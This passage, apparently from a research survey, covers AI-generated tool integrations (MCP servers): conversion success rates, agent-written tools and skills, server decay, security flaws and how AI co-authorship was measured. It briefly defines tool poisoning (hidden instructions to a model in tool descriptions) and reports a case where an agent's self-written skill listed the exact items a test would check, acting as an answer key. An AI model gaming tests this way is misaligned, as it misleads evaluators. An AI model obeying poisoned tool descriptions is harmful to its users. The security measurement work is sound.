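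The more recent *ToolRosella* (2026) reports a similar success rate of 61.5 per cent after repair, across 122 scientific repositories. It produced 1,580 callable tools, and agents with these tools completed 84 per cent of their test tasks. The two systems worked on different repositories, so their similar conversion rates do not show that progress has stalled. *Paper2Agent* (2025) uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build MCP servers from papers and their code. It demonstrates the method in three case studies, which are too few to estimate a success rate.

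People can do this work too, but they take longer. Ouyang and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write wrappers by hand for some of the same repositories. In most fields, Code2MCP's success rate was close to the students', and it took tens of minutes rather than hours. The students had at least three years of experience with Python but only a basic knowledge of MCP, so a specialist might have been quicker. *ToolRosella* reports a smaller advantage, 4.4 times the speed of human engineers.

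### Results with weaker and stronger models

Few papers run the same system with several models, although this is the most direct way to find out whether the supply of integrations depends on model capability. Chen and colleagues provide the best comparison. They ran OOPS with five models on the same 12 APIs and reported these average F1 scores:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Endpoints | Request parameters | Responses | Constraints |
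|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | 73.7 | 46.3 | 71.0 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.40 | 84.2 | 78.6 | 77.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | $5.00 | 96.7 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2.00 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.00 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 90.5 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, did worse than its averages indicate, because they leave out two APIs on which it failed to trace the links between files and got every endpoint wrong. Counting those two as zero lowers its endpoint score from 73.7 to 61.4. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini allow a cleaner comparison because they come from the same company and generation. For request parameters, nano scored 78.6 and mini scored 97.2. There was little left to gain by moving from GPT-5 mini to Gemini 3 Flash.

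The software around the model mattered about as much as the model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the dependency graph with a simple agent that explored the repository on its own, GPT-5 mini scored only 61.9 for endpoints, about what the much weaker Flash-Lite scored with the graph. The simple agent often stopped after reading only some of the files. Better engineering can therefore increase the supply of integrations without better models, and a forecast based only on model capability would leave this out.

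Ni and colleagues and Wölflein and colleagues also varied the model, though on smaller tests. In a fourth comparison, *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a description of what an MCP server should do, without documentation or existing code, and compared the results with 86 real servers. The table shows the results for OpenAI models that wrote each server in a single pass. "Task success" measures an agent's performance with the generated tools relative to its performance with the original ones.

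| Job | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documentation, with one example in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | 3 working tools from 117 endpoints |
| | GPT-3.5 | 19 |
| Turning a repository into a tool, with ToolMaker | GPT-4o | 12 of 15 tools correct |
| | o3-mini | 9 |
| The same tasks, with OpenHands | GPT-4o | 3 of 15 tools correct |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 |
| | o3-mini | 1 |
| Writing a server from a description | GPT-4o | 21% of servers run; task success 15% |
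| | GPT-4.1 mini | 32%; 20% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 74%; 33% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 76%; 37% |

Xia and colleagues' results span the longest period, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The share of servers that ran rose more than threefold in that time, and most of the gain came with GPT-4.1. Task success rates are low partly because the test gives models a short description, which can't specify everything the original server does. The test also excludes servers that need outside credentials, so it measures how well models write servers in general, which is only part of connecting an agent to an outside service.

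The models' results on repositories do not match their general reputation as programmers. OpenHands had set its benchmark record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet it built fewer correct tools with that model than with GPT-4o. Both systems did worse with o3-mini, a later reasoning model. In OpenHands, o3-mini took fewer than two actions per tool on average, so it often stopped before properly attempting the task. A difference of one or two tools out of 15 may be due to chance.

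The supply of integrations written from documentation and source code, at least, clearly depends on model capability. With a weak enough model, the same pipeline produces almost nothing. The unmodified Llama 3 8B returned no valid records when it had no example to copy. Model capability therefore matters far more for these integrations than for those that a compiler builds from an existing specification.

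None of these papers places its models on a common scale of capability, so the results still don't yield an elasticity. They do suggest that the elasticity isn't constant, because model improvements add less as a pipeline approaches a perfect score. OOPS is already close to a perfect score for endpoints, while the conversion of repositories, at 61 to 64 per cent, has more room to improve. Better models might also lead people to attempt integrations they would not have tried before, but these tests can't detect that effect because the researchers chose the APIs and repositories in advance.

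## Tools that agents write while working on a task

An agent that can run code and has the right credentials can write a missing integration in the middle of a task, then discard the code or keep it for later. Discarded code adds to deployed capability but never appears in a registry. A count of published tools therefore depends partly on how often agents store the code they write.

### The first tool-making systems

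Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, built LATM, a system in which a strong model writes tools for a weaker, cheaper one. GPT-4 writes a general Python function for each task from three solved examples. For finding a meeting time that suits everyone, one of the six tasks, the function finds where people's free periods overlap. If the function crashes, GPT-4 uses the error message to try again. It then turns three more examples into calls to the function, checks the answers, and packages the function with these sample calls. With this package, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much per call as GPT-4, only has to translate each new request into a function call.

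Given only a few solved examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 18.9 per cent of the scheduling problems correctly and GPT-4 answered 55.6 per cent. With the tool, both models solved all of them. Across the six tasks, the tools raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average accuracy from 38 to 95 per cent and GPT-4's from 66 to 96 per cent. Only GPT-4 succeeded in making the scheduling tool, producing a valid function in three of five attempts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in all five.

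Cai and colleagues also added a dispatcher, a cheap model that checks whether the store already holds a suitable tool. If it doesn't, the system solves the request another way and saves it until it has enough similar requests to build a tool. The dispatcher chose correctly about 95 per cent of the time.

Qian, Han and colleagues (2023), in *CREATOR*, separated making a tool from using it within a single model. ChatGPT first writes a general function, such as a solver for three simultaneous equations, and ignores the particular numbers in the question. In a separate step, it writes the code that calls the function with those numbers. An interpreter runs both pieces, and ChatGPT revises them if there is an error. The baselines on MATH, a set of competition problems, help to show where the gain comes from:

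| Method | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in prose | 37.9% |
| Writing a program for each problem | 49.8% |
| The same, with correction of errors | 53.9% |
| Writing a tool and its call in one step | 57.2% |
| Writing them in separate steps (CREATOR) | 59.7% |

Writing, running and correcting code, without making any tools, accounts for 16 of the 22 points between the first row and the last. LATM's gains may have a similar explanation, because its baseline models wrote no code. The tools in both papers only calculate and don't connect to outside services, so they are not integrations in the sense used here.

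### Stored tools compared with fresh code

Testing whether stored tools help requires comparing them with code that the same model writes afresh using the same amount of compute. *TroVE* (2024) describes a system that builds a library of functions and periodically prunes it, which shrinks the library by 74 to 90 per cent. On MATH it originally scored 20 per cent, against 12 per cent for the same model without a library. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) found that this advantage came almost entirely from extra attempts. When both sides had 15 model calls per problem, the model without a library scored 24 per cent and TroVE scored 25 per cent, and TroVE reached that score only after the researchers corrected an error in how it selected answers.

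Low reuse is one likely reason. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that agents solving scientific problems used most tools from earlier methods only once or twice. Its own method breaks tools into basic operations, such as unit conversions, and agents used many of these 10 to 50 times or more.

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, carried out the most useful test with recent models. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 office work from two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with four online services and has 174 tasks. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, mostly involving documents and spreadsheets. The agents worked with ready-made tools, with a shell (a text interface through which they can run any program or script), or with some combination. In one version, the prompt encouraged them to save tools in a folder that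 persisted from task to task. The table gives average scores and estimated model costs per task:

| What the agent could use | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tools | 44.9%, $1.20 | 45.3%, $0.66 | 41.1%, $0.73 | 39.8%, $0.52 |
| Programs that call ready-made tools | 52.9%, $0.64 | 45.1%, $0.54 | 40.1%, $0.61 | 37.8%, $0.48 |
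| Shell and ready-made tools | 67.2%, $0.55 | 66.3%, $0.60 | 47.2%, $0.60 | 45.5%, $0.42 |
| Shell | 69.4%, $0.37 | 67.1%, $0.56 | 48.5%, $0.48 | 44.6%, $0.40 |
| Shell and stored self-made tools | 67.1%, $0.35 | 66.4%, $0.61 | 46.9%, $0.50 | 45.9%, $0.44 |

Agents with only a shell beat agents with only ready-made tools in every comparison, and at lower cost. On TheAgentCompany, the shell agents' commands often included programs that send web requests, so these agents were in effect writing integrations as they worked. The gap there depends partly on the 60 ready-made tools, which the researchers built because the benchmark has none, and a better set might have narrowed it. On APEX-Agents, which comes with its own tools, the gap was only five to seven points.

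Storing self-made tools changed little. Compared with the shell alone, scores moved by between −2.3 and +1.3 points, and costs by between −5 and +10 per cent. Across the four runs, the agents created 75 tools and reused 42 of them in a later task. The tasks in these benchmarks vary a good deal, though, and an agent that prepares the same report every morning would have more chances to reuse its tools.

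Agents also neglect functions they have already written. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that, over chains of related requests, coding agents' reuse of their own earlier functions fell by 8 to 24 points between the second request and the last, even though the requests listed those functions. Reuse is more common within a single problem. *VESTA* (2026) reports that its statistical analysis agent called 79.5 per cent of its 303 self-made tools again while working on the same problem, although the average was only 1.87 calls per tool.

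The case for stored tools is stronger with small models. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion parameters to write and use tools. During training, the model wrote each tool from easy examples and earned a reward if a copy of itself could use the tool to answer harder questions. The copy was given only the tool's schema, so a confusing schema lowered the reward. On ten kinds of puzzle that were absent from training, the model scored about 80 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same model with LATM's prompting and 55.7 per cent without tools. It used about 100 output tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with 3,206 for reasoning in prose.

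A model of the same size that learned to write new code for each question scored 63.2 per cent on those puzzles. The two models had different training, so reuse may not explain the whole gap. But together with Mak and colleagues' results, this suggests that stored tools mainly give a model abilities that a strong model already has.

Some agents build complete integrations at run time. Alita searches the web for suitable code, copies the repository, sets up the software it depends on and runs it. *MCP-Zero* (2025) proposes that an agent first search for an existing tool, build one by Alita's method only if nothing fits, and then register the new tool for others to use. The public stock of tools would then grow, but only if agents actually publish what they build.

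### Skills that agents write for themselves

Agents can also store what they have learned as a skill, a folder of written instructions for one type of task, sometimes with scripts and reference files. A skill might explain how to call a particular API and which errors to expect. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both curated and agent-written skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, with automatic checks of the results. The curated skills came from public repositories or from contributors' own expertise. For the agent-written skills, an agent read the task and wrote a skill without solving the task. A fresh session of the same agent then attempted the task with only that skill.

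| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills helped the agents a great deal, so they could follow good instructions, but they did worse with instructions they wrote themselves than with none. The lack of benefit is better established than the size of the loss. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the same benchmark.

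The researchers examined a few runs with extreme results to see what went wrong. With Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent did not open the self-written skill in 10 of 12 runs. This can explain why the skills didn't help, but an unopened skill shouldn't lower a score by 11 points. Missing runs could account for about three points at most, so some other difference between the sets of runs may have contributed.

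With Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial, and in one case writing the skill left no time for the task. In another case, the agent wrote that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres. Agents in later sessions relied on this and calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, although the researchers have since changed that test to also accept the millimetre reading. In the clearest success, the agent listed the exact items that the test would check, so its instructions were more an answer key than a reusable skill.

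*FinSkillBench* (2026) reached a similar result with investment tasks, where the agent had 12 turns to write a skill, reload it and solve the problem. Self-written skills usually did not help in a single attempt. They might help if agents kept, tested and corrected them over many tasks, which the benchmark did not try. Testing seems to matter. In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026), the researchers turned written operating procedures into tools and checked them against labelled cases from production. The tools stopped improving without feedback from the environment.

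### Running code against an API

An agent with a general shell can run any program and access whatever the machine can. Cloudflare's *Build a search and execute MCP server* describes a narrower design for services that have an OpenAPI specification. The server has only two tools, `search` and `execute`, however large the API is, and the agent calls both by writing short pieces of JavaScript.

Take the earlier request for popular Tetris games in assembly. If someone published GitHub's API in this way, the agent could first pass the following code to `search`:

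```js
async () => {
  const spec = await codemode.spec();
  return Object.entries(spec.paths)
    .filter(([path]) => path.startsWith("/search"))
    .map(([path, ops]) =>
      [path, ops.get.parameters.map(p => p.name)]);
}
```

The server runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, where it can read the specification but cannot call the API. The agent gets back a short list of search endpoints with their parameters, and the rest of the specification never enters the text that the model reads. The agent then writes code for `execute`:

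```js
async () => {
  const found = await codemode.request({
    method: "GET",
    path: "/search/repositories",
    query: {q: "tetris language:assembly",
            sort: "stars", per_page: 5}
  });
  return found.items.map(r =>
    [r.full_name, r.stargazers_count]);
}
```

`codemode.request` is an ordinary function that the server's developer writes once. It runs outside the sandbox, adds the user's access token and sends the request to GitHub. The token never enters the sandbox, so the model's code can't read it. By default, the sandbox also blocks direct connections to other addresses.

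In this example, the second piece of code returns only names and star counts. The server cuts off any reply at about 6,000 tokens. The design has no built-in way for a user to approve each request inside `execute`, so the developer has to add an approval step to the request function.

How much context this saves depends on the length of the tool definitions. Assume, purely for illustration, that an ordinary definition takes 200 tokens and that `search` and `execute` take 500 each. Assume also that the search code and its reply take 400 tokens, and the code for `execute` another 100. If the host shows the model every definition at once, the counts for GitHub, before the final results, are:

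| Design | Tools | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One tool for each of 1,114 operations | 1,114 | 1,114 × 200 = 222,800 |
| GitHub's official server, as Mastouri and colleagues counted it | 51 | 51 × 200 = 10,200 |
| Search and execute | 2 | 2 × 500 + 400 + 100 = 1,500 |

On these assumptions, search and execute uses about 150 times less context than one tool per operation and still covers the whole specification. For an API with seven operations or fewer, separate tools would use less context. They also let the agent call the right tool without searching first.

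Cloudflare's guide includes no test of how well agents perform with the two tools. The nearest evidence is in the second row of Mak and colleagues' results, where agents wrote programs that could only call ready-made tools. This used 15 to 57 per cent fewer tokens than calling those tools one at a time. Scores stayed within two points in three of the four comparisons and rose by eight points in the fourth. Cloudflare's design gives agents more freedom, since their code can call any operation in the API.

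A provider that replaced 1,114 tools with two would lower the public count by 1,112 without reducing what agents can do. Public counts also miss the code that agents write privately, and Stein warns that the counts may lose their meaning as more of this code goes unpublished.

### When a stored tool pays for itself

An agent's developer can store a tool or let the agent write the code again each time. Storing it is cheaper if

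number of uses × cost of rewriting > cost of building + testing + upkeep

Dividing the right-hand side by the cost of rewriting gives the threshold, the number of uses at which the two options cost the same. Strictly, the agent's spending on finding and calling the stored tool should first be subtracted from the cost of rewriting. If a call costs as much as writing new code, the tool never recovers its cost. A stored tool can also add to the cost of tasks that don't need it, because its definition is still included in the model's input. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) makes this point and reports that limiting the Codex agent to one code-running tool cut its costs on a set of software bugs by 19.9 per cent.

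*AgentProofBench* (2026) measures how many uses it takes to recover the cost of writing a program in a related choice. To check whether a web agent has completed its task, a model can judge each time or write a checking program once and reuse it. If writing the program costs C and each run costs c, the average cost over k uses is c + C/k. In model fees alone, the program typically paid for itself after 12 uses with a cheaper model and 10 with a more expensive one, though individual cases ranged from 2 to 36. These figures exclude upkeep, and they compare the program with a fresh judgement each time, which may cost less than writing fresh code.

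The expensive model cost more than four times as much for building the program, yet the threshold hardly moved, because each fresh judgement also cost more. A general fall in model prices should work the same way. If every cost in the formula is a model fee and all fees fall by the same proportion, the threshold stays where it is. It moves when some costs fall faster than others, and people's time is the most likely to lag behind. The following figures are invented to show the effect over one year:

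| Situation | Rewriting, per use | Building | Testing and upkeep | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People test and maintain the tool | $0.05 | $0.50 | $49.50 | 1,000 |
| Model fees fall to a tenth; people still test and maintain | $0.005 | $0.05 | $49.50 | 9,910 |
| Fees fall to a tenth; models also test and maintain | $0.005 | $0.05 | $0.45 | 100 |

Better models can raise the threshold even at constant prices, because they need fewer attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average to produce a working integration, while one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time needs 1.05. The cost of rewriting falls by almost half, and the threshold nearly doubles if testing and upkeep cost the same as before. This assumes the agent notices when an attempt fails. If it doesn't, every rewrite could introduce a hidden error, which is a reason to keep a tool that someone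 has tested.

Rising capability can therefore raise or lower the number of published tools. As long as people do the testing and upkeep, cheaper rewriting favours one-off code. Tools with few users would be the first to stop being published, since a published tool's uses add up across everyone who installs it. A server for a popular service could easily pass 9,910 uses a year, while one for a small company's booking system might not. If models take over testing and upkeep as well, even rarely used tools could be worth storing.

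Mak and colleagues' results fit the first possibility, since stored tools brought their agents no clear saving. But they tested two models from about the same time, so their results cannot show whether the threshold is rising. Security and compliance can also be reasons to keep tools. The researchers recommend a fixed set of approved tools where security or compliance rules forbid agents to run arbitrary code, and those rules would still apply if rewriting tools used fewer resources.

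If one-off code does replace published tools, more capable models could reduce the number of published tools even as deployed capability rises. A forecaster who measured integration supply by the number of published tools would then wrongly conclude that more capable models reduce it.

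## Errors, security flaws and upkeep in generated integrations

Besides missing the code that agents write for themselves, a count of published tools includes many servers that have stopped working or never worked.

### How many listed servers work

In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) report that 57.7 per cent of deployments succeeded when they tried to run MCP servers on a large scale. Some of the other servers may only have lacked credentials or a particular setup, but an agent can't use those either until someone supplies them.

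Servers that work at first can also fail later. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) selected 1,869 projects with remotely hosted servers from the platform Smithery and tested them weekly for three months. The share of servers that worked fell from 72.7 per cent in the first week to 52.0 per cent in the twelfth. They attribute the decline mainly to compatibility problems that arose as the software changed.

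This is a net loss of 28 per cent of the servers that worked at the start, or about 3 per cent a week. Economists call such a loss depreciation, the part of a stock that wears out in each period. At 3 per cent a week, a stock of 1,000 working servers needs 30 repairs or replacements every week to stay the same size, or 1,560 a year. If all of these were new servers and nobody removed the old entries, a registry would list 2,560 servers at the end of the year, of which 1,000 worked. The rate may fall once the most fragile servers have failed, but three months of data from one platform aren't enough to tell.

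Padilla (2026) found in *Exposed by Design* that servers reachable from the public internet disappeared much faster, with 41.6 per cent gone within three days. Padilla takes this as a sign of rapid deployment cycles. Some of these servers may have been short-lived tests or have moved to a new address, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a maintained integration lasts.

The evidence on abandonment is mixed. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which covers six marketplaces, classifies over half of the projects as low-value or abandoned. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Of the 17,190 that gave a usable GitHub address, 2,548 (15 per cent) pointed to a repository that no longer existed. But the median repository had received an update only 16 days earlier, which doesn't suggest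 widespread neglect. The registry was just eleven months old, though, so few servers had had time to fall into disuse, and a recent update doesn't prove that a server works.

### What happens when an API changes

An integration can break even if nobody changes its code. For example, the `create_card` tool in the generated Trello server described earlier has an input called `idList`, which specifies the list that the new card belongs to. If Trello renamed this parameter to `listId`, the tool could stop working.

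The server still describes the old input to the model. When a user asks for a new card, the model fills in `idList`, and the call passes every check because it matches the tool's schema. The handler then sends the request to Trello's API, which returns an error because it requires `listId`. The simplified handler shown earlier doesn't check for error codes, so it passes the error message to the model as if it were a normal result.

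The model may infer from the message that the name has changed, but it can't send `listId` because the tool has no such input. Someone has to update the server unless the agent can also run code and call the API directly.

A change to an optional parameter can be harder to notice. If GitHub renamed `sort` in its repository search, the API might ignore the old name and return results in the default order with a success code. A user who asked for the most popular Tetris games would get the best text matches instead, with no error message.

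In both cases, the server still starts and lists its tools, so a simple availability test would count it as working. The problem can't be detected from the official registry either, because it doesn't store tool definitions. The registry does record packages and server addresses, and Kraishan found that 15.7 per cent of the 8,900 servers with several versions had at least one package or address withdrawn. Changes to tools are more common. In the published versions of 515 servers, Liu and colleagues found that developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and dropped another 22.1 per cent.

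Bug reports show that most faults arise where a server connects to other software. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, classified 407 closed reports from popular Python projects. About 32 per cent of the faults involved the server's tools and the services behind them, a category that would include a renamed parameter. Another 29 per cent involved the connection to the host application, and 27 per cent the server's own installation and environment. Missing or incompatible software libraries alone accounted for 12 per cent. Only 5 per cent were ordinary programming mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026), based on 833 discussion threads, also reports that faults often arise at these boundaries. A model that writes cleaner code would therefore prevent only some of these faults.

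Even an update that breaks nothing may affect agents. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 alter the tools of 123 servers over several rounds while keeping them compatible with old calls. On the same 201 tasks, task-completion scores then fell by 13.7 per cent for GPT-5.4, 14.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The same three models also did 4 to 12 per cent worse with 50 real older versions of servers than with the current versions. This suggests that the real updates helped, although the researchers take it as confirmation that change harms agents. Alternatively, both results may mean that agents do best with the version the researchers wrote the tasks for.

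### Updating only the affected tools

After an API change, a maintainer can run a generator such as AutoMCP again on the new specification. This replaces the whole server, including any logging, security checks or other code that programmers have added since. Pujara, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *DeltaMCP*, present a system that rewrites only the tools that a change affects. It takes the server's code and both versions of the specification, and works in four steps:

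1. Like AutoMCP, it replaces all references in the specifications with full definitions.
2. Oasdiff, an existing comparison program, lists the differences between them.
3. DeltaMCP splits this list by endpoint and pairs each set of differences with the code of the matching tool. The full list can exceed 500,000 tokens, too many for the model to process at once.
4. A language model rewrites each affected tool, and DeltaMCP inserts the new code into the server without changing the rest.

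In the Trello example, the comparison would show that `listId` had replaced `idList` in one operation. The model would then rewrite one of the server's 255 tools.

Pujara and colleagues trained three small open models on more than 2,000 examples from successive versions of Microsoft's Azure Storage API. They tested their system, DeltaMCP, on five version changes in a different Azure API and compared it with full regeneration by AutoMCP. DeltaMCP changed far fewer tools. It used about 0.1 per cent of the processor and 10.5 to 12.5 megabytes of memory, while AutoMCP used 3 per cent and about 30 megabytes. They also scored the code on whether it compiled, whether an agent could use it and whether it matched the new specification. DeltaMCP's scores stayed steady, while AutoMCP's fell in the updates where it changed more tools.

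The savings in computing resources matter little because full regeneration already uses few. The figures also evidently leave out the language model itself, since models of this size need gigabytes of memory. Preserving programmers' additions would be more valuable, but the test servers came from AutoMCP and apparently contained none. The researchers also did not measure how much time a maintainer would save.

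It is also unclear how often this job needs a language model. If nobody has edited the generated tools, a compiler could use fixed rules to regenerate just the changed operations. A model is useful mainly when it has to fit an API change into code that someone has customised.

### One description file per API

Axel Dunkel, who proposes his own format in *DADL*, argues that automatically generating servers solves the wrong problem, because a generated server takes as much work to deploy and run as a handwritten one and has its own credentials to protect.

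Dunkel's alternative is to write a description file for each API and let one shared program, the runtime, read all of them. The core of an entry for the Trello tool would look like this, with its inputs listed below:

```yaml
create_card:
  method: POST
  path: /cards
  access: write
  description: "Create a new card"
```

When an agent calls the tool, the runtime builds the web request from this entry and looks up the credential, which is listed in the file only by name. The `access` label lets an organisation set one rule for all tools that write data. An entry can also include hints about details missing from the API's specification. Agents find and call the tools through `search` and `execute`, much as in Cloudflare's design.

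If Trello renamed `idList`, a maintainer would edit the entry and the runtime would reload the file without a restart. Someone would still have to notice the change, and Dunkel concedes that description files go out of date just as servers do. The main saving is that many of the installation and library faults that Taraghi and colleagues found would arise once, in the runtime, instead of separately in every server. But a fault in the runtime could disable every integration.

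The format doesn't suit APIs that need a persistent connection or a custom calculation to sign each request. Dunkel reports that a language model can usually draft a file from an API's documentation, and that the first working tool takes less than an hour. He doesn't directly compare the format with ordinary servers, so the savings in upkeep haven't been demonstrated. If the format spread, integrations could multiply while the number of servers stayed the same.

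### Defects and security flaws

Even an integration that works can be unsafe or hard to maintain. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, ran automatic code checkers on 1,899 open-source servers. They found serious bugs in 14.4 per cent of the servers and serious "code smells" in 66 per cent. These are passages that may work but are hard to maintain, most often because their logic is too complex. They consider both problems similar to those in other open-source software.

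They also found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2 per cent of servers and tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent. In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model. Kraishan found none in 14,353 servers, but his scanner could detect only open forms and recovered tool definitions from just 4,238 repositories. Even so, about 230 of those repositories would have contained tool poisoning at a rate of 5.5 per cent. The two scanners probably use different definitions of tool poisoning, although the set of servers had also changed by 2026.

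In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser searched more than 19,000 repositories for the security vendor TrendAI. One AI agent flagged 17,558 possible flaws, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers had another agent check a random sample of 2,287, and it kept 438. They then confirmed by hand that 93 of these were exploitable. They conclude that between 3.1 and 8.6 per cent of the repositories contain an exploitable flaw.

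The 93 confirmed cases are 4.1 per cent of the sampled findings, but in that estimate Oliveira and Fiser apply the percentage to repositories. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 findings instead gives about 610 flaws, which would affect at most 3.2 per cent of repositories. Their allowance for genuine flaws that the checking agent rejected would raise this maximum to 5.4 per cent. Flaws that the first agent never flagged would add to both figures.

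The studies count different things, so their percentages can't be combined or read as a trend:

| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | General vulnerabilities that a code checker found | 7.2% of 1,899 servers |
| Kraishan | High-severity weaknesses, corrected for false alarms | About 7.6% of 14,353 servers |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Exploitable flaws, leaving out missing logins | 3.1–8.6% of repositories, by their estimate |
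| *Rethinking MCP Security* | Anything that at least one of eight scanners flagged | 96.89% of servers that responded |

Most of the servers in Kraishan's total accept network requests without proper access controls, whereas Oliveira and Fiser excluded servers that merely lacked a login. Kraishan checked a sample of his scanner's findings by hand and found only 56 per cent correct. In Oliveira and Fiser's review, only 21 per cent of the last agent's findings were correct. The 96.89 per cent in the last row is therefore a poor measure of how many servers are unsafe, especially since each additional scanner can raise it but not lower it.

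### Whether AI-coauthored servers are worse

Oliveira and Fiser also looked for signs of AI authorship, and their two measures gave opposite results. Traits such as emoji, decorative boxes and heavy error handling appeared in 42.6 per cent of the repositories with confirmed flaws. They estimate that AI helped write at least 20 per cent of all repositories, so by this measure AI-written code looks more likely to have flaws. But GitHub's records showed AI bot activity in only 3 per cent of the flawed repositories, compared with 8.3 per cent overall, which makes it look less likely.

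Neither comparison is strong. There were 68 flawed repositories, so 3 per cent is about two repositories, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The 20 per cent figure is a cautious judgement based on traits whose frequencies ranged from about 8 to 50 per cent, so it may not be the right baseline for the 42.6 per cent.

Size could also explain the link between the traits and flaws, since a large repository has more room for both. In Kraishan's data, the odds of a high-severity finding nearly doubled with each 2.7-fold increase in the number of files. The traits also may not always come from a language model. The file with the most defensive code, 14,764 blocks, came from converting a REST API into an MCP server, which a rule-based compiler can also do.

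No study seems to compare AI-coauthored servers with others of similar size, age and purpose, and Liu and colleagues did not measure failure rates separately for the two groups. Forecasters therefore have no good reason yet to assume that AI-coauthored servers deteriorate faster or more slowly than others.

### The cost of repair compared with the cost of building

Models have made some integrations very cheap to build, such as ToolMaker's at about a dollar each. No study appears to report the cost of keeping such a tool working for a year, so there is no direct way to compare how much models have lowered building and maintenance costs.

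Changing the code is only part of a repair. Someone must first notice the fault and find its cause, then test the fix against the live service, release it and get users to install it. Models can help with the code, as SpecFix did when it repaired faulty specifications. Noticing a fault can be harder, especially when an API ignores an outdated parameter and still returns a success code. Testing may require an account with the service.

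Finding the cause of a fault often depends on information that only the user has. Taraghi and colleagues found that MCP-related faults led to longer discussions than other faults in the same projects. When the fault was in the connection to a host, developers often had to ask users about their settings, launch commands and logs. A model that writes code would also need access to the user's computer to collect these itself.

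If nobody has customised a server, its maintainer can generate it again, so coding a repair need not take more effort than coding a new server. The other steps in a repair still take time. If models reduce the effort of building much faster than the effort of those steps, people will publish more servers than they can maintain, and the share of listed servers that work will fall as the total rises.

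## How much of the growth in tools is due to AI authorship

Despite these losses, the number of published tools has grown very quickly, and coding agents have helped write a rising share of them. The most detailed figures on both trends come from the UK AI Security Institute survey, for which Stein dated public MCP servers by their repositories' creation dates and searched the repositories for traces of coding agents.

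### What the Institute counted

Stein collected servers from GitHub and the registry Smithery. The GitHub search covered repositories with at least one star whose name, description, tags or README (a repository's front-page documentation) contained "mcp server". Stein also checked two popular lists of servers to make sure no prominent ones were missing. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and repositories without a star, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check that each entry was a server, and kept only those whose documentation clearly defined their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

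By this count, the stock rose from about 4,888 tools in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026, a 36-fold increase. Stein read each server's documentation only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, so a tool that a developer added in summer to a January server counts as a January tool. This understates growth. But the count also leaves out servers that their owners deleted before the survey, which understates the early stock and overstates growth.

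Some of the growth also comes from the low starting point, since MCP was only two months old in January 2025. If developers had published the same number of tools every day since the launch, the total would still have grown about sevenfold by February 2026.

### How the survey detected AI assistance

The survey used the records that programmers leave on GitHub. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project. Stein classed a server as AI-coauthored if its repository contained any one of four traces:

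- a "Co-Authored-By" line that names a coding agent, which many agents add automatically
- a configuration file for a coding agent, such as `CLAUDE.md`
- a commit or pull request from an agent's own account, such as `copilot[bot]`
- a mention of an agent by name in a commit message or pull request

The search covered up to 10,000 commits, the 30 most recent pull requests and the full list of files in each repository. For the main results, Stein counted only traces from a repository's first 30 days, so that a server didn't qualify merely because its developer started using an agent later.

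On this measure, 5,494 servers (28.3 per cent) and 64,489 tools (36.3 per cent) were AI-coauthored. Among newly created servers, the share rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. The February figure may be based on few servers, because the survey collected its newest servers on 1 February. However, Stein's blog post on the same project gives a similar figure of 55 per cent for January 2026.

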